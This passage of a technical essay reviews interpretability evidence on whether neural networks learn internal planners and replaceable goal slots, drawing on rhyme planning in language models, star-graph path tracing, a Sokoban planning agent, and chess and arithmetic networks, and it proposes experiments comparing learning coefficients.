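Researchers have to examine a network's activations to tell a planner from a policy that gives the same answers. They can use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the network's later moves, from those activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Searching for Search* gives the example of probes that seemed to detect "king safety" in the chess program AlphaZero but may have picked up the number of pieces on the board. Interventions give better evidence, because if changing an activation changes later behaviour in the expected way, the network depends on that activation. An intervention can also test for a goal slot, since replacing the goal stored there should redirect the whole plan.

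### Rhymes chosen in advance

Much of the work on planning in language models concerns rhyming couplets, because a writer can choose the last word first and then lead up to it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it". At the line break, the model already represented the word "rabbit", and it then wrote a line about a starving rabbit. When the experimenters suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They could also make the model produce an unrelated word, such as "green", instead of a rhyme by inserting that word's representation.

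Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token of a new prompt. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, and the words before the rhyme also changed.

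This is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem, because in most of the models the intervention worked well only at the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme. The intervention would also change the rhyme of a model that doesn't plan and uses that word only when it reaches the end of the second line. Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second lines did lead up to their rhymes to some extent.

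Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found little planning of this kind in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a new rhyme, but the line it then wrote generally made that rhyme no easier to reach than its original line did. The larger models usually began the second line with little planning, then retrieved the right sound from the earlier text when the line was nearly over.

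Some of the disagreement may come from treating stored information as a plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. They replaced those activations with activations from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples, although this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, so the information at the line break had hardly any effect on their output.

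Where the mechanism exists, it works somewhat like a goal slot. It works with many different rhymes, and inserting a new one steers the line toward it. But the slot holds only a word or a sound, and the experiments don't show that the model compares candidate lines.

The mechanism doesn't seem to serve other tasks either. In four examples with Gemma2 9B, changing the output of two attention heads reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the effect of steering the rhyme. The same heads contributed little, and a different head mattered most, when the model answered questions and had to choose "a" or "an" to suit a noun it had not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe planning in Qwen-3 as piecemeal. They think a model first learns to plan where doing so most reduces its loss, and may plan for "an accountant" without planning for a rhyme.

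Both tasks need only a small amount of planning, so connecting them to a shared planner could take more parameters than two separate mechanisms. We might still expect them to share a planner if training favoured reuse above all else. Hanna and Ameisen also note that ordinary language-model training may do little to encourage planning. The training text supplies the correct next word even after the model has predicted a wrong one, so the model never has to continue from the results of its own bad plan.

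### Finding a path in a single pass

Graphs let researchers control how many steps a plan needs. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central node. The network receives the links and a target at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on that branch. The branches look alike near the centre, so the network has to trace the links between the centre and the target. In the main experiments, it has to do this in one forward pass.

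The table shows the longest branches on which each network beat chance. For every trained network, training covered one branch length at a time and gave feedback only on the final answer.

| Network | Steps |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

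These networks accept any end node as a target, so their goal can change with the input. But they may not compare candidates, as a search would. When the small transformer solved graphs with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the path between the target and the centre, which suggests that it traced the links backwards. Tracing gives the answer by direct calculation, like Gauss–Jordan elimination. Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes fit this explanation. On problems beyond its range, 95 per cent of its wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch, as if it had stopped tracing too soon.

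A transformer can in principle look much further ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a construction with k layers that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, or 33 steps with eight layers. Each additional layer nearly doubles the distance. One way to do this is to join paths. If one layer has found all the links that span two steps, the next can join pairs of them into links that span four.

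This reduces the number of parameters that a network without recurrence needs for planning. If each joining operation takes 1,000 effective parameters, five of them cover 32 steps with 5,000 parameters, whereas 32 separate copies of a one-step operation of the same size would take 32,000. The earlier count of dp parameters for d steps therefore applies only when the steps have to happen one after another.

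Training often failed to find solutions that the network could represent. After Xu and colleagues taught the small transformer to write out its steps and then gradually removed the written steps, it could solve six-step graphs with two branches in a single pass. When trained only on final answers, the same kind of network failed at four steps and memorised the training graphs. Similarly, some large models trained on shorter problems could solve problems of up to eight steps, but those trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never beat chance.

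With enough training graphs, the tracing rule should have a lower λ than the memorised table, for the same reason that the modular addition rule does. But training ended with the table. Longer training might have produced the rule, as in grokking, but a lower λ would not guarantee that.

### A planner in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence of a learned planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull a box, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that learns from reward and has no built-in model of the game. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square on the board, and the network runs all three layers three times before each move.

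In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict which way the agent would next push a box off each square. Together, the predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes grew from both ends and often changed when they met an obstacle. They also became more accurate when the experimenters made the agent wait before its first move, which gave the network more time to compute.

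To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations to remove the squares on the short route from the plan and add the first step of the long route. When they changed the agent's planned path, it solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent after random changes of similar size. When they changed a box's planned path, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent.

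Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to individual channels. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all squares. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. A typical path channel has high values on the squares from which a box will move right. Erasing the values that path channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

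The weights between the channels build the plan step by step:

1. Boxes and targets start short pieces of a route.
2. One group of weights extends each piece by a square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. It favours straight lines over turns.
3. A wall produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it, so that another route can develop.
4. If two routes use the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

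The network therefore evaluates alternatives and chooses between them. Its procedure extends beyond the boards it trained on. The original agent failed on a 40 × 40 version of one level, but it succeeded after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2. A table of stored routes would not improve in this way. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained independently.

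#### What this planner reuses

The DRC uses the same weights for every box and every square, as the argument from reuse would predict, but its designers built in much of this sharing. It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position. A 3 × 3 convolution between two sets of 32 channels has 9,216 weights, while separate weights for each of the 64 squares in the playable area would take 589,824. The network also runs the same three layers repeatedly. The architecture fixed both kinds of sharing before training, which determined only what the shared weights compute.

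The network is less compact where training could have produced more than one solution. It has 20 channels for the paths of boxes, although boxes move in only four directions. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest two reasons. Several channels in different layers can extend a plan across more squares before each move, and separate channels for the near and distant future let two boxes cross the same square in different directions at different times. Both uses help to solve levels, so better performance may have outweighed any benefit from a more compact plan.

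#### Whether it has a goal slot

The planner works with any arrangement of targets because it reads their positions from the board, much as A* works with any destination. But the agent's general aim of moving boxes onto targets is built into its weights. The weights that read the board start routes backwards from targets, and these experiments show no separate variable that could make the same planner keep boxes away from targets.

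The route interventions left the targets in place, so they don't test whether a target is represented in the network as a replaceable goal. A more direct test would remove the internal signal for a target from its real square and add it to an empty one. The experimenters would have to repeat this edit at every step, because the network receives the board image again each time. If the agent then pushed a box to the empty square, the target signal would be acting as a slot that can hold different goal positions.

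Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer and compare its path channels to a learned measure of value. They also show that the agent's preferences depend partly on how the search runs. The reward penalises every step, but the strength of a path doesn't represent its length. Short paths usually win because they connect to a target first. When they started the network with a 13-step path and a 7-step path that each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer one. Changing this preference would require changing the search, whereas under the argument for a goal slot, the goal would be separate from the search.

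Bush and colleagues also report planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan and in a feedforward network that plays Sokoban. These agents were trained separately, so the results don't show whether one network would use the same planner for two games.

### Chess and arithmetic

In an earlier case of planning, Jenner and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that a strong chess network looks a few moves ahead when choosing a move. They didn't investigate whether it could plan more generally. Every chess game has the same final goal, so playing well doesn't require a planner that could accept a different goal.

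In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic, by contrast, with many simple heuristics instead of a single procedure. Some neurons respond to patterns in the numbers, such as one number falling within a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit the pattern. The model answers correctly when enough of these heuristics raise the probability of the correct answer.

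Such a system can be compact. To add two numbers below 100, one set of rules could use the last digits, which have 100 possible combinations. Another could sort each number into one of 20 blocks of five, which gives 400 combinations. For 47 + 36, the last digits 7 and 6 mean the answer ends in 3, and the blocks 45–49 and 35–39 mean it lies between 80 and 88, so it must be 83. These 500 rules cover all 10,000 sums in far less space than a complete table, but they don't carry out the usual method of addition.

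Each rule is also used for many different sums, so heuristics can be reused extensively without a general algorithm, like the shared policy in the earlier comparison.

### Goals supplied in a prompt

johnswentworth's remark in early 2024 that external search didn't work very well is out of date. Language-model agents now take a goal from a prompt and pursue it through long tasks, writing plans and revising them as they go. The star graphs show how much written steps can help. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards, the models learned to solve 20-step graphs in only 20 training updates.

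This ability doesn't require a search module inside the network. In a star graph, a model can write the target, find the node linked to it, write that node and repeat. Each pass only has to look up one link in the prompt, and twenty such passes solve a problem that seems to need a 20-step planner. More complicated agents may generate several plans, but they can compare them in the written text, with each pass using a general policy for what to write next.

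Following a prompted goal also doesn't show that the network stores one, because the model has access to the prompt at every token. Researchers could test for a stored goal by removing every mention of the goal partway through a task, including mentions in the agent's notes. The unfinished work might still reveal the goal, so they would also need to give the agent a new situation without such clues. If the agent still pursued the old goal there, the goal would have to be held somewhere other than the visible text.

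### Comparing λ for a planner and its alternatives

These interpretability studies identify mechanisms but don't compare their learning coefficients. The star graphs would be a good first comparison, because one small transformer can learn either to trace a six-step path or to memorise its training graphs. Researchers could produce the tracing network by gradually removing written steps, and the memorising network by training on final answers. They would then train both on the same graphs, with the same weight decay, until their losses matched, and test them on new graphs to confirm that each still used its original kind of solution.

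They could then estimate the LLC of both networks using the behavioural loss, the same sampling settings and several loss scales, and repeat this with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training graphs. The memorising network's LLC should rise with the number of stored cases, while the tracing network's should eventually level off. If tracing had the lower LLC but ordinary training still produced memorisation, degeneracy would not have predicted which solution gradient descent finds.

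This would not compare search with a shared policy, since a star graph offers no useful shortcut and tracing may not count as search. Sokoban would suit that comparison better. Researchers could train two copies of the DRC to reproduce the same moves on the same levels, and penalise one of them whenever a probe could read a future route from its activations. The penalised network might still contain a plan that the probe cannot read. To check, they could give both networks extra computing time and look for other activations that redirect their routes. A network would be a plausible example of a policy without search only if it did not gain from the extra time and had no plan that they could redirect.

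The two networks would also need to reach the same loss on the training levels, including difficult ones where heuristics tend to fail. If they did, their LLCs could be compared directly. If the network without search could not match the planner, the experiment would instead measure a trade-off between loss and λ. Varying the share of difficult levels would show how much of the planner's advantage came from loss and how much from λ.
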